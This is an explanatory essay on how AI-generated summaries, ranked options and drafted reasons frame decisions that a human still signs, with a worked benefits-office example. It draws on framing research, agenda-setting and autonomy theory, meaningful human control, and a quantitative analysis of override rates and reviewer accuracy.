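# Interpretive independence: how people keep judging AI-generated framings instead of only approving them

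## What does an AI settle before a person decides?

Interpretive independence is the ability to work out what a matter is about without adopting an AI system's account of it. It is part of human oversight, in which a person approves, corrects or rejects what a machine proposes. Public offices, hospitals and employers now use AI systems to condense files, rank options and draft reasons, while a person still signs the decision. Many of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. How much the person who signs is judging depends partly on what the AI did with the matter before they saw it.

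In an invented case, a caseworker in a benefits office has to decide what to do about a claimant who reported new earnings six weeks late. The file is about 4,000 words long and contains the claim form, correspondence, two employer statements, notes of phone calls and a doctor's letter. An AI system turns it into a 150-word summary, three ranked options and a drafted reason. The options are to stop the benefit and recover the overpayment, to cut the benefit and recover the overpayment, or to pass the case to the fraud team. The first is labelled "recommended" and already ticked. The drafted reason is "the claimant failed to declare earnings within the required period". The caseworker reads the summary, finds nothing odd in it and clicks "approve".

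Every sentence on that screen is true, but the summary leaves out the claimant's hospital stay, which the doctor's letter says covered four of the six weeks. Much of the rest follows from that omission. The question seems to be whether the claimant met the deadline, and the answer is plainly no. If the summary had mentioned the stay, the caseworker could have been asked whether the claimant had a good reason for missing the deadline, which takes some thought. The list has no option to accept the late report or to write to the claimant and ask. Stopping the benefit is listed ahead of cutting it and is already ticked, so it is what happens if the caseworker simply approves. The phrase "failed to declare" also implies that the claimant was at fault, which "declared late" would not.

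All of this is framing, which means presenting a matter in a way that determines what counts as relevant, which options exist, and how they are worded.

Real offices have begun to work in much this way. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that reviews the material from an appeal hearing, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling in about five minutes. The state referee who held the hearing must then approve the ruling. Unlike the invented caseworker, the referee has at least heard the parties. In April 2026, Britain began using a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The responsible minister, Norris (2026), told Parliament in *Asylum* that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. According to an earlier answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists had found 9% of the summaries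 in the pilot inaccurate or incomplete. Such checks are useful, but whether a doctor's letter counts as missing information depends on what the checker thinks the case is about.

### The framing effect

The classic evidence that wording alone can reverse a choice comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain rescue. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. In the first, 400 people would die for certain, and in the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600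 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, even though saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

In their explanation, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and each further life saved or lost adds a little less than the one before. If the reference point is that everyone dies, saving 200 is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, or v(200) > ⅓·v(600), where v is the value a person attaches to an outcome. People therefore choose the sure thing. If the reference point is that nobody dies, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so people choose the gamble. People also give middling and high probabilities less weight than they deserve, which strengthens each preference. The facts don't fix the reference point, so people take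 it from the wording.

Framing also includes how a problem is divided. In the same paper, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and, alongside that, between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people, and the opposite pair by only 3%. Combined, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these combined figures to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair. People had chosen the worse pair because the problem was split in two. A system that gives the caseworker a claimant's entitlement and debt as separate tasks splits a problem in the same way, and neutral wording would not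 fix that.

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of the acts, the outcomes and what they depend on. They attributed the frame partly to how the problem is formulated and partly to the norms, habits and character of the person deciding. The screen supplies only the formulation, so the caseworker's own norms, habits and character leave room for interpretive independence.

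AI systems also respond to framing, which matters because people with a side to argue wrote many of the letters in the file. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retold moral, medical and legal dilemmas to favour different values while keeping the facts the same. Three small open models changed their decision in 36% to 47% of cases. Neutral paraphrases changed it in 18% to 22%, so about half of the effect is ordinary instability, but the half that comes from slant is still substantial. The wording of the odds can also affect a model's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same probability as either the chance that a step would succeed or the matching chance that it would fail.

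In Chandramouli and Gernand's *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), reading more about a problem usually reduced the effect of gain and loss wording on a model's choice but rarely eliminated it. The study used variants of the disease problem about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Before choosing, a model could open up to four of seven cards giving details such as cost, timing and side effects. With no cards, the six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap shrank in all six once they could open two cards. However, the study could establish that the gap was within 10 points, the threshold in its analysis plan, in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, and GPT-4o-mini had a wider gap with four cards (66 points) than with none (60). None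 of the six worked through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Models that do so were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording in an earlier study that Chandramouli and Gernand cite, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four scenarios to 198 students. Students who opened at most one card chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points before rounding. Among students who opened more, there was no clear gap. The study cannot show that reading the file protects a caseworker from the summary's wording. The students decided for themselves how much to read, and those who read more may already have been harder to sway. The outbreak and fund scenarios always came first and were worded as gains, while the storm and wildfire scenarios always came last and were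 worded as losses, so the effect of wording cannot be separated from the effects of topic and fatigue. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble, which can move people toward the safe option under either wording. Some groups had so few decisions that the data for the students who read more are compatible with a gap of more than 10 points.

### Setting the alternatives as a form of power

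In political science, agenda-setting means determining which issues and options come up for decision. Schattschneider (1960) wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He argued that political opponents, unlike college debaters, do not agree beforehand on what the issue is, and whoever defines it has already won much of the fight.

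Robert Dahl defined power narrowly in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To find such power, one looks at who prevailed in decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that A can also work to keep certain issues from coming up, and that when A does this well there is no decision to look at. Steven Lukes went further in 1974, arguing that A may shape what B perceives and wants, so that B has no grievance to raise. David Hubert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power* calls this preference shaping.

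Someone studying the benefits office with Dahl's method would look for cases where the caseworker disagreed with the system's recommendation and the recommendation prevailed. They might find none, because accepting the late report was never listed as an option, so nobody argued for it and the log records agreement. Bachrach and Baratz would look at what the list left out. The kind of power Lukes describes would take longer to develop. After a year of such screens, the caseworker may come to think that these cases are about lateness.

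An AI system can also influence which cases reach a person in the first place. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps pick which benefit claims get a review. The department promises that staff will make every decision on the selected cases, but that promise does not cover the selection itself, and the department is keeping some of the criteria confidential.

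Agenda-setting seems the right description of what an AI summariser does, provided we include the people behind the software when asking who set the agenda. One might object that a summariser cannot exercise power because it wants nothing. Bachrach and Baratz partly answer this in a footnote, where they observe that people can dominate without being conscious of it, simply because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. They had people in mind, but people also shape the summaries in a benefits office, including whoever wrote the template with three options and whoever decided what the summary should treat as relevant. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, locates the power in such choices of categories, which turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score before anyone decides anything.

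### The human in the loop

The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that the AI's output takes effect only after a person reviews or approves it. Norris used the phrase for the asylum tool. This safeguard gives the person formal agency, the recorded power to decide, but does not ensure substantive agency, the practical ability to understand, question and change what is decided. Tony Bader, a company executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that signatures identify who was accountable, but someone or something else may have shaped the decision. Ji adds that most work on human oversight is about the professional using the AI, although the claimant also needs room to understand and question what is going on.

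Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can produce an error of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, as the caseworker does by stopping the benefit because the box was ticked. It can also produce an error of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as with the unopened doctor's letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

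Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on later judgment, even when the person knows that answer to be doubtful. It does not require laziness; someone can work hard on a problem and still end up too close to the number they started from. A common measure is the weight of advice:

W = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final judgment. If the caseworker first puts the overpayment at £400, the AI gives £1,000 and the caseworker settles on £700, then W is 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a break of two weeks, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's figure counted for nearly as much in the final estimate as the expert's own. That is not yet a mistake. When advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate,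 going about halfway toward it is roughly what a rational person would do, and the harm comes when the pull persists although the advice is bad.

The formula also requires the person's initial judgment, I. A caseworker who sees the AI's summary before the file never forms one, so nobody, including the caseworker, can work out how far the AI moved the result.

### Answer, framing and next question

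Automation bias and anchoring mostly concern answers, as does some of the theory. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice. With probability ε a person acts as the advice directs, and with probability 1 − ε they do what they would have done anyway; ε grows with use and fades with disuse. The model explicitly leaves out a person who takes in the advice and forms a different plan from it. A framing can influence such a person. The caseworker could reject all the recommendations, think the matter over, and still treat it as a question about a deadline.

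An AI may supply an answer, a framing or a next question, and it helps to keep these separate. An answer is a proposed result, such as stopping the benefit. A framing is the account of the case in which that result looks sensible. A next question is a suggestion about what to look into, such as "Do the two employer statements agree?"

An AI can frame a case without giving an answer. If the office removed the "recommended" label and the tick, the caseworker would get no answer from the AI but would still get its summary and its three options. Answers and framings also need different checks. The caseworker can test an answer by redoing the calculation or looking up the rule. A faulty framing can pass every such test because each sentence in it may be true, so someone has to open the file or see the case laid out another way to find the fault. Experiments on AI summaries and suggested wording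 try to measure how much difference framing makes.

An AI's framing is even harder to notice when it comes as a suggested question, because the person has nothing to approve and the question feels like an invitation to think. The caseworker who pursues it may spend twenty minutes comparing the employer statements, find and correct a real discrepancy, and never get to the doctor's letter.

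## What makes a decision a person's own?

The caseworker who clicks "approve" has formal agency because the records name them as the person who decided. Their substantive agency depends on what they could have done with the case in practice, which the records don't show. Economists and philosophers drew similar distinctions long before AI summaries became a concern.

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argues that people's freedom lies in what they are actually able to do and be, not just in what the rules permit. An affluent person who fasts may eat as little as a destitute person who starves, but only the first could have chosen to eat. Two caseworkers who each stop a benefit with one click, leaving identical log entries, can differ in the same way. One had the file open, an hour to spare and a supervisor who accepts departures from the recommendation. The other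 had forty cases waiting and no way to enter an option beyond the three listed.

But real options are not enough to make a decision a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom from autonomy. Freedom is the ability to act, on some accounts with enough resources and power to make one's wishes effective. Autonomy concerns whether the wishes and values behind the act are one's own. The caseworker with an hour to spare might still have taken their whole idea of the case from the summary, and so see no reason to decide differently even though they were free to.

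### Two meanings of endorsement

The best-known account of what makes a motive one's own comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An addict may crave a drug and also wish not to act on the craving. If this unwilling addict gives in anyway, they can truthfully say that the force behind the act was not their own. Another addict might be content to act on the craving. The tradition that Frankfurt started treats endorsing a desire, which means standing behind it on reflection, as the mark of autonomy.

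In AI-assisted decisions, endorsing a framing or recommendation means almost the opposite: approving it without examining whether it is right. The two meanings converge when someone or something else has shaped the person's reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Frankfurt argued that a manipulated person's second thoughts may be as tainted as their first. Checking the second thoughts against third thoughts raises the same problem, since those may be tainted too.

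Frankfurt revised the account several times in reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, one later version relied on a person's "satisfaction" with their motives, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance. Frankfurt was writing about desires, and the idea transfers badly to reading AI-generated summaries. The caseworker felt no resistance to the summary because the one fact that would have troubled them was missing.

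In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) offered a more useful repair. He kept the idea that autonomous people identify with what motivates them, but added that the process of identification must itself meet certain constraints. He called this procedural independence. Influences that destroy it include manipulation, deception and the withholding of relevant information, which can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the caseworker thinks hard about the summary, weighs the three options and sincerely stands behind stopping the benefit. They have endorsed the decision in Frankfurt's sense, but they lack procedural independence. They have also endorsed the summary's framing in the other, unflattering sense of approving it without examining it.

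Procedural independence allows some information to be left out. A 150-word summary of a 4,000-word file rightly omits more than 96% of the words, so what matters is which omissions are relevant. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still fall short of autonomy. Some philosophers therefore also require substantive independence, meaning that people must form their aims without being constrained by others. That seems the wrong standard for a caseworker, whose job is to apply rules that a legislature made. A caseworker needs a fair chance to see how those rules bear on the case.

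### Tracking and tracing

Another line of work starts from control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) examine when people remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, and they intend their answer to apply to other systems too. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop, and even makes a causal difference, but controls very little.

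Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons. An agoraphobic who sees someone outside in need of rescue and knows they ought to help, but cannot leave the house, fails this condition because the phobia would keep them indoors whatever the reasons were. Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, can't blame the coin afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act and turn the two conditions into requirements for people and machine together.

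The first requirement is tracking, which means that the combined system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed with the facts. One example of a system that fails this requirement is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

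The same test exposes what went wrong in the benefits office. Let f be a file, s(f) the summary that the system makes of it, and d the decision that the caseworker reaches from the summary alone. Take two files that differ only in that f₁ contains the hospital stay and f₂ does not. If the summary omits the stay, the two summaries are the same, and so are the decisions:

s(f₁) = s(f₂), therefore d(s(f₁)) = d(s(f₂))

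A caseworker who works only from the summary cannot respond to a difference that the summary leaves out, however intelligent and conscientious they are.

The second requirement, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who meets two conditions. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. They must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Tracing fails here because no one person meets both conditions. A benefits office would have the same problem if its software supplier knew that summaries tend to omit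 medical letters, while its caseworkers knew only that they would answer for the decisions.

A decision can meet both requirements and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both, and is to blame because of that. The tracking requirement also does not specify whose reasons count. They may be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's, so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

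### When somebody signs and nobody judged

Walton (2026) argues in *The Decision No One Authored* that an organisation can satisfy tracking and tracing and still produce decisions that nobody judged. In Walton's example, a firm buys a hiring system trained on past records to predict which applicants will be "high performers" and rank them accordingly. A recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to advance. She can override it at any time, and the firm can name her as the person responsible. But neither she nor anyone else at the firm considered what a high performer is or whether the firm should hire on that basis, because the definition came with the product.

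Walton separates two failures that are often both called a "responsibility gap". In the older one, no person is closely enough involved in an outcome to bear responsibility for it. In the other, which Walton calls the answerability gap, many people are closely enough involved, but none of them exercised judgment over the evaluative frame, the standard of merit that the decision rests on.

A defender of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that their tracking condition already covers this. It requires a system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, and a system that measures merit by a biased history doesn't. Walton accepts the reply for the sake of argument and considers a case where the frame is correct. A system sorts customer-support requests by how likely they are to escalate, using an undisputed definition of escalation. It responds to the right reasons, and its operators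 understand it. Yet the person working through the queue may never have asked how good a prediction must be before they act on it. Whether a frame is correct therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone has judged it carefully.

Walton argues that judgment is needed at five points: the ends the system serves, the standards for its output, the checking of that output, the moment of acceptance, and the final form that somebody answers for. The first two can be settled once, away from the daily work. A physician who uses AI to draft notes did not invent the standards for medical records, but the medical profession set them deliberately and the physician accepted them by joining it, whereas the hiring firm only bought a product. The physician then checks each draft against what happened during the visit, corrects it and signs it. They may do this quickly and still be the author of the decision.

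This standard is demanding, perhaps too demanding. A recruiter who could defend the definition of "high performer" if asked would still fail it, because Walton requires that somebody actually made the judgment, not just that they could. Even where the vendor thought carefully about the label, Walton finds a gap if nobody asked whether it suited this firm and this job. Many offices without any AI would fail too. Walton concedes that the failure is old but holds that fluent AI output makes it easier to commit and harder to see, which is plausible but has been argued rather than measured.

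The distinction still helps in the benefits office, where the first question is whether anyone ever decided that these cases are about lateness. If nobody did, the caseworker is the person most likely to be blamed for a bad outcome. According to Walton, this is because blame tends to fall on the front-line approver, who is closest to the act and easiest to replace.

### The person the decision is about

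If the decision is wrong, the caseworker may get a reprimand and the claimant may lose their home. Ji turns to people in the claimant's position, using a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Her 2006 paper *Big Decisions* compares decision theory to Newtonian physics because both work for things of medium size. Some decisions are too big for decision theory because they change the person who makes them, often irreversibly, so that person may no longer value what they valued when they chose.

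People can enter such a change in three ways. In opting, they face it as a choice, aware of the life they are giving up. In drifting, they take one small step after another and never notice that they have committed themselves. In converting, something moves them into a new outlook. In Ji's own reading of the term, converting is coercive.

Ji argues that AI systems can turn opting into one of the other two while it still looks like choice. A system ranks paths, estimates a person's chances or classifies their need, and the person then applies, accepts or doesn't appeal. But the system has already made one path look realistic and another look foolish, in terms the person cannot examine. Ji calls this the illusion of opting. Having many options doesn't help if they all come from the same source. One example is a student who picks computer science when AI seems to make the degree valuable, while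 the same technology is changing the entry-level jobs the degree was supposed to lead to. The student makes this choice without being lied to or losing any options.

In Ji's view, the ability to form and revise aims itself weakens. For this reason, Ji also criticizes work on recourse, the study of how people can reverse an automated decision against them. Such work usually looks for something the person could change to get a better result. A claimant might learn that they should report earnings within the period next time, which is usable advice but assumes that the case was about the deadline.

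Ji's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure anyone's capacity to choose before and after using an AI system. It shows how choice could look intact while the capacity behind it fades, but not how often this happens. Most benefit decisions are not "big" in Ullmann-Margalit's sense either. Her idea of drifting applies to them best, because it doesn't require a single large decision. A claimant who accepts a decision about lateness, then a repayment plan, then a note on their record may end up as someone the office considers unreliable without ever having had an occasion to object.

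### Everyone borrows framings

An obvious objection to this is that nobody thinks without relying on other people. The caseworker learned what a late report is from a trainer, depends on a doctor to say what a hospital stay involves, and asks a senior colleague about hard cases. If a decision isn't a person's own when they borrow a framing, then nobody has ever made their own decision.

The objection defeats only accounts on which independence means having no outside sources, and few philosophers hold such an account. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that an autonomous person need not be the ultimate source of their values and only has to be able to assess them critically. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar allowance for airline pilots, who have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics they will never meet. Pilots have a duty to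 check beforehand, personally or through others, that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. So dependence is acceptable if people can inspect what they depend on, personally or through others. The remaining question is whether an AI system differs in this respect from a teacher or an expert.

A summarising tool differs from a trainer in scale, because it can frame every case in the country, while a trainer with odd ideas about hospital stays misleads only one class. Printed forms have long had the same reach, and a form with no space for "reason for delay" would also leave out the hospital stay. But anyone who looks at the form can see that the space is missing, whereas an AI summary is new text for each case and reads as complete whatever it has left out.

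Sameness across users matters more. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of overlooking the doctor's letter. If they read the file independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three work from one summary that has a 20% chance of omitting the letter, the chance is 20%, so the second and third reviewers don't reduce the risk. Using a different AI system for the second opinion may not fix this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) put the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the two models gave strikingly consistent answers despite coming from different companies. Sameness can also be good, since claimants with identical cases should get identical decisions, and human caseworkers often don't give them.

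A user can question an AI system as easily as a colleague, and it will reply at length, but it is less clear how much the reply is worth. When Coan and Surden gave GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024) standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could come up with, the models reversed themselves in every case. A colleague who did this would soon stop being useful as an adviser, because their agreement would carry no information. Later models may reverse themselves less readily.

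Walton's point about questioning would still hold after that improvement. A person who is asked "why this standard?" has to answer for what they say, and may find that they have no good answer and change their mind. When an AI system changes its output, nobody has answered for anything. The same is true of a textbook, yet people can sensibly rely on textbooks, and on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, because publishers, professional bodies and courts stand behind those sources and can penalise errors. An office could back its summaries in a similar way, for example by making a named official answerable for the template and the supplier liable for omissions. The lack of accountability therefore comes from how organisations now use AI, and they could change it. Sameness will be harder to remove, since it is much of the reason for buying a single system.

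### AI in judges' chambers

Courts are a hard case because a judge's job includes giving reasons, and AI systems are now good at writing them. Avery (2026) collects examples in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, put the paragraph into a judgment and called the tool "jolly useful". In the United States, Judge Kevin Newsom asked several models what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. German courts use systems that sort cases, extract facts and assemble draft judgments.

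Supporters of using AI to interpret legal texts make a reasonable case. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein oppose the practice, but their *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) summarises the case fairly: the models draw on huge amounts of ordinary language, an automated process may avoid some human biases, and it costs very little. The legal scholars Arbel and Hoffman think AI can already interpret contracts well enough for many cases in which courts now use more expensive methods. Coan and Surden think AI is most promising for straightforward questions in busy lower courts. They add that it should be compared with actual judges, who have many limitations too.

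Grimmelman and colleagues reply that supporters have yet to show that the method is reliable or that it measures the right thing. Small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question often changed the answer, sometimes enough to change who would win. Even a stable answer may not reveal what a law means. They also argue that a persuasive legal opinion, which used to be decent evidence that somebody had done the reasoning, is much weaker evidence now that a machine can produce one without that work.

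Coan and Surden take a position in between, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment". A court that uses AI to remove value judgments from a hard case only moves them elsewhere, such as to the choice of model or the wording of the question. In their experiment, the AI's answers depended heavily on that wording. The judge who writes the question is still making a contested legal choice, possibly without noticing.

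Avery questions whether an AI's output would have the authority of law, even if the AI reasoned exactly as a good judge does. Avery cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who holds that due process involves one person hearing another and answering their arguments in good faith. But Avery allows that authorship may not matter, and that signatures, votes and publicly stated reasons may supply all the authority that law needs.

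The evidence on reliability will soon be out of date because it concerns particular models, but conservation of judgment should hold for longer, since somebody will always have to decide what to ask. It also explains why the examples above differ so much. Birss said that he had been about to write the same paragraph himself, so he already had a view to check the output against. A judge who asks because they don't know the answer has no such view. Busy lower courts stand to save the most time, but their judges also have the least time for checking, so some of the time saved there may come from judging less.

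### A test in five conditions

Nobody wrote these accounts with a benefits office in mind, but together they suggest a working test. It is a synthesis, and none of the authors proposes it in this form. A decision is a person's own, in the substantive sense, to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Access: the person can get at the underlying material as well as the AI's account of it.
2. Competence: they know enough about the subject, and about how the system tends to fail, to notice when something is missing.
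3. Time: they have long enough to look at the material and think about it.
4. Authority: they can reject the recommendation and also the question, for example by adding an option, without being penalised for it.
5. Responsiveness to reasons: they would have decided differently if the relevant reasons had been different, including reasons that the framing left out.

Access, competence, time and authority make up meaningful decision capacity. These conditions address familiar complaints about operators who are in control in name only. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, for example, lists limited knowledge, short decision times and the bias that can come from how information is presented. Responsiveness is a separate condition because a person can have the capacity and not use it. Judging consists of this responsiveness, which comes from the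 tracking requirement, applied here to a person at a desk.

The caseworker has access to the full file if the system still links to it. They are probably competent too, since reading a doctor's letter and knowing when the rules excuse a late report are ordinary parts of the job, though they may not know that the system tends to omit such letters. They are less likely to have enough time. The file takes about 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an office that allows ten minutes a case has already decided that the caseworker will rely on the summary. The caseworker's authority is limited. They can pick any of the three options, but if the screen has no field for a fourth, they cannot accept the late report even after finding the letter.

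The caseworker's decision was not at all responsive to the hospital stay. If there had been no stay, they would have seen the same screen and clicked the same button. They might well have caught a wrong date or a sum that didn't add up, which would show some judging, but only of matters inside the framing.

Now suppose the caseworker opens the file, reads the letter and sees that the claimant was out of hospital for two of the six weeks. They check the rules, conclude that two weeks was long enough to report the earnings, and stop the benefit. Another caseworker might disagree, but the decision is this caseworker's own because they would have decided differently if the stay had covered all six weeks. The log entry is identical to the one in the first scenario.

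## How can judging be told apart from endorsing, and when does it improve the result?

It's impossible to tell from one log entry whether the caseworker judged the case, but there might be a pattern across thousands of entries. The easiest thing to count is the override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer departs from. This rate includes overrides that introduce mistakes as well as those that correct them, so a reviewer who overrides a tenth of the recommendations isn't necessarily making better decisions than one who never overrides, even if they look more independent.

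### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose three reviewers each decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the AI's recommendation is wrong in 100 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who overrides the AI either corrects an error or introduces one.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
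| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 900 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 9% | 930 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 11% | 830 |

Reviewer C has the highest override rate and the worst results, with 70 more wrong decisions than A, who approved everything. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that how often people follow an AI determines only a range for their accuracy. Here, a reviewer who overrides 100 recommendations could get from 800 to 1,000 cases right.

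The same arithmetic shows when review is worth having. Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review turns a share e·h of all cases from wrong to right and a share (1 − e)·f from right to wrong. It therefore helps only if

e·h > (1 − e)·f

which is the same as

e > f / (h + f)

B catches 60 of 100 errors, so h is 0.6, and overrides 30 of 900 right answers, so f is about 0.033. B's review therefore helps if the AI's error rate is above about 5.3%. For C, h is 0.2 and f is 0.1, so the error rate would have to be above one third for C's review to help.

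Now suppose the office installs a better AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, and B reviews its answers as before. B corrects 12 of the 20 errors but spoils about 33 of the 980 right answers, so accuracy falls from 98% to about 96%. B's skill hasn't changed, but there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. At this error rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors improves accuracy only if they wrongly override fewer than about 1.2% of right answers. B may notice that the AI has improved and override less often, which would limit the damage. But someone who just becomes more reluctant to override will also miss more errors. If B caught half as many errors and spoiled half as many right answers, B would correct 6 errors and still spoil about 16 right answers. B's review would beat approving everything only if B's rate of wrong overrides fell much faster than B's rate of catching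 errors.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate how well a person can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before acting (the criterion). For overrides, sensitivity is z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity is about 2.1 for B and 0.4 for C, while their criteria are fairly close, at 0.8 and 1.1. So C's problem is telling which recommendations are wrong, and an instruction to override more or less often would not fix it. Reviewers with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. A reviewer who overrode 30 wrong recommendations and no right ones would match B's 930, but would leave 70 of the AI's errors uncorrected, while B leaves 40 and adds 30 new ones.

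Those mistakes may not be equally serious. If each error that B catches matters ten times as much as each one B introduces, B's break-even point drops from 5.3% to about 0.6%. Counting the time spent checking raises it. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking a whole document takes 27 minutes and an error that slips through wastes ten hours, so even a perfect checker should check everything only if the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The paper tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, but the calculation applies equally to people. If the caseworker takes 17 minutes a file and each missed error also wastes ten hours, the threshold would be 2.8%. That counts only the office's hours, not what the claimant loses.

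### Planting errors

The log doesn't contain e, h or f, because it doesn't record which recommendations were wrong. An office can estimate h with seeded cases, which contain a known error and are mixed in with real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. It also needs cases where it knows the recommendation is right, because otherwise it wouldn't notice C's 90 bad overrides.

B's 60% may be too high. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40% of the time when it came without an explanation and about 38% when it came with one. A reviewer with h at 0.4 and B's f would break even at an AI error rate of 7.7%.

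Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with five answers, a checklist that marked each answer right or wrong, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the score to either a colleague or an AI grading system, then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the deserved one.

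When the proposed score was too low, teachers ended up 1.38 points away on average if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague figure. When the score was too high, the averages were 1.93 for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, with no clear difference.

A teacher who left the score unchanged would have been 3 points off. So even when the low score came from a colleague and the page all but gave the correct answer, nearly half of the error remained on average. The AI label increased the remaining error, but most of it was there without the label. Anchoring on the proposed score would explain that larger part, and Goulas and colleagues report that teachers anchored strongly.

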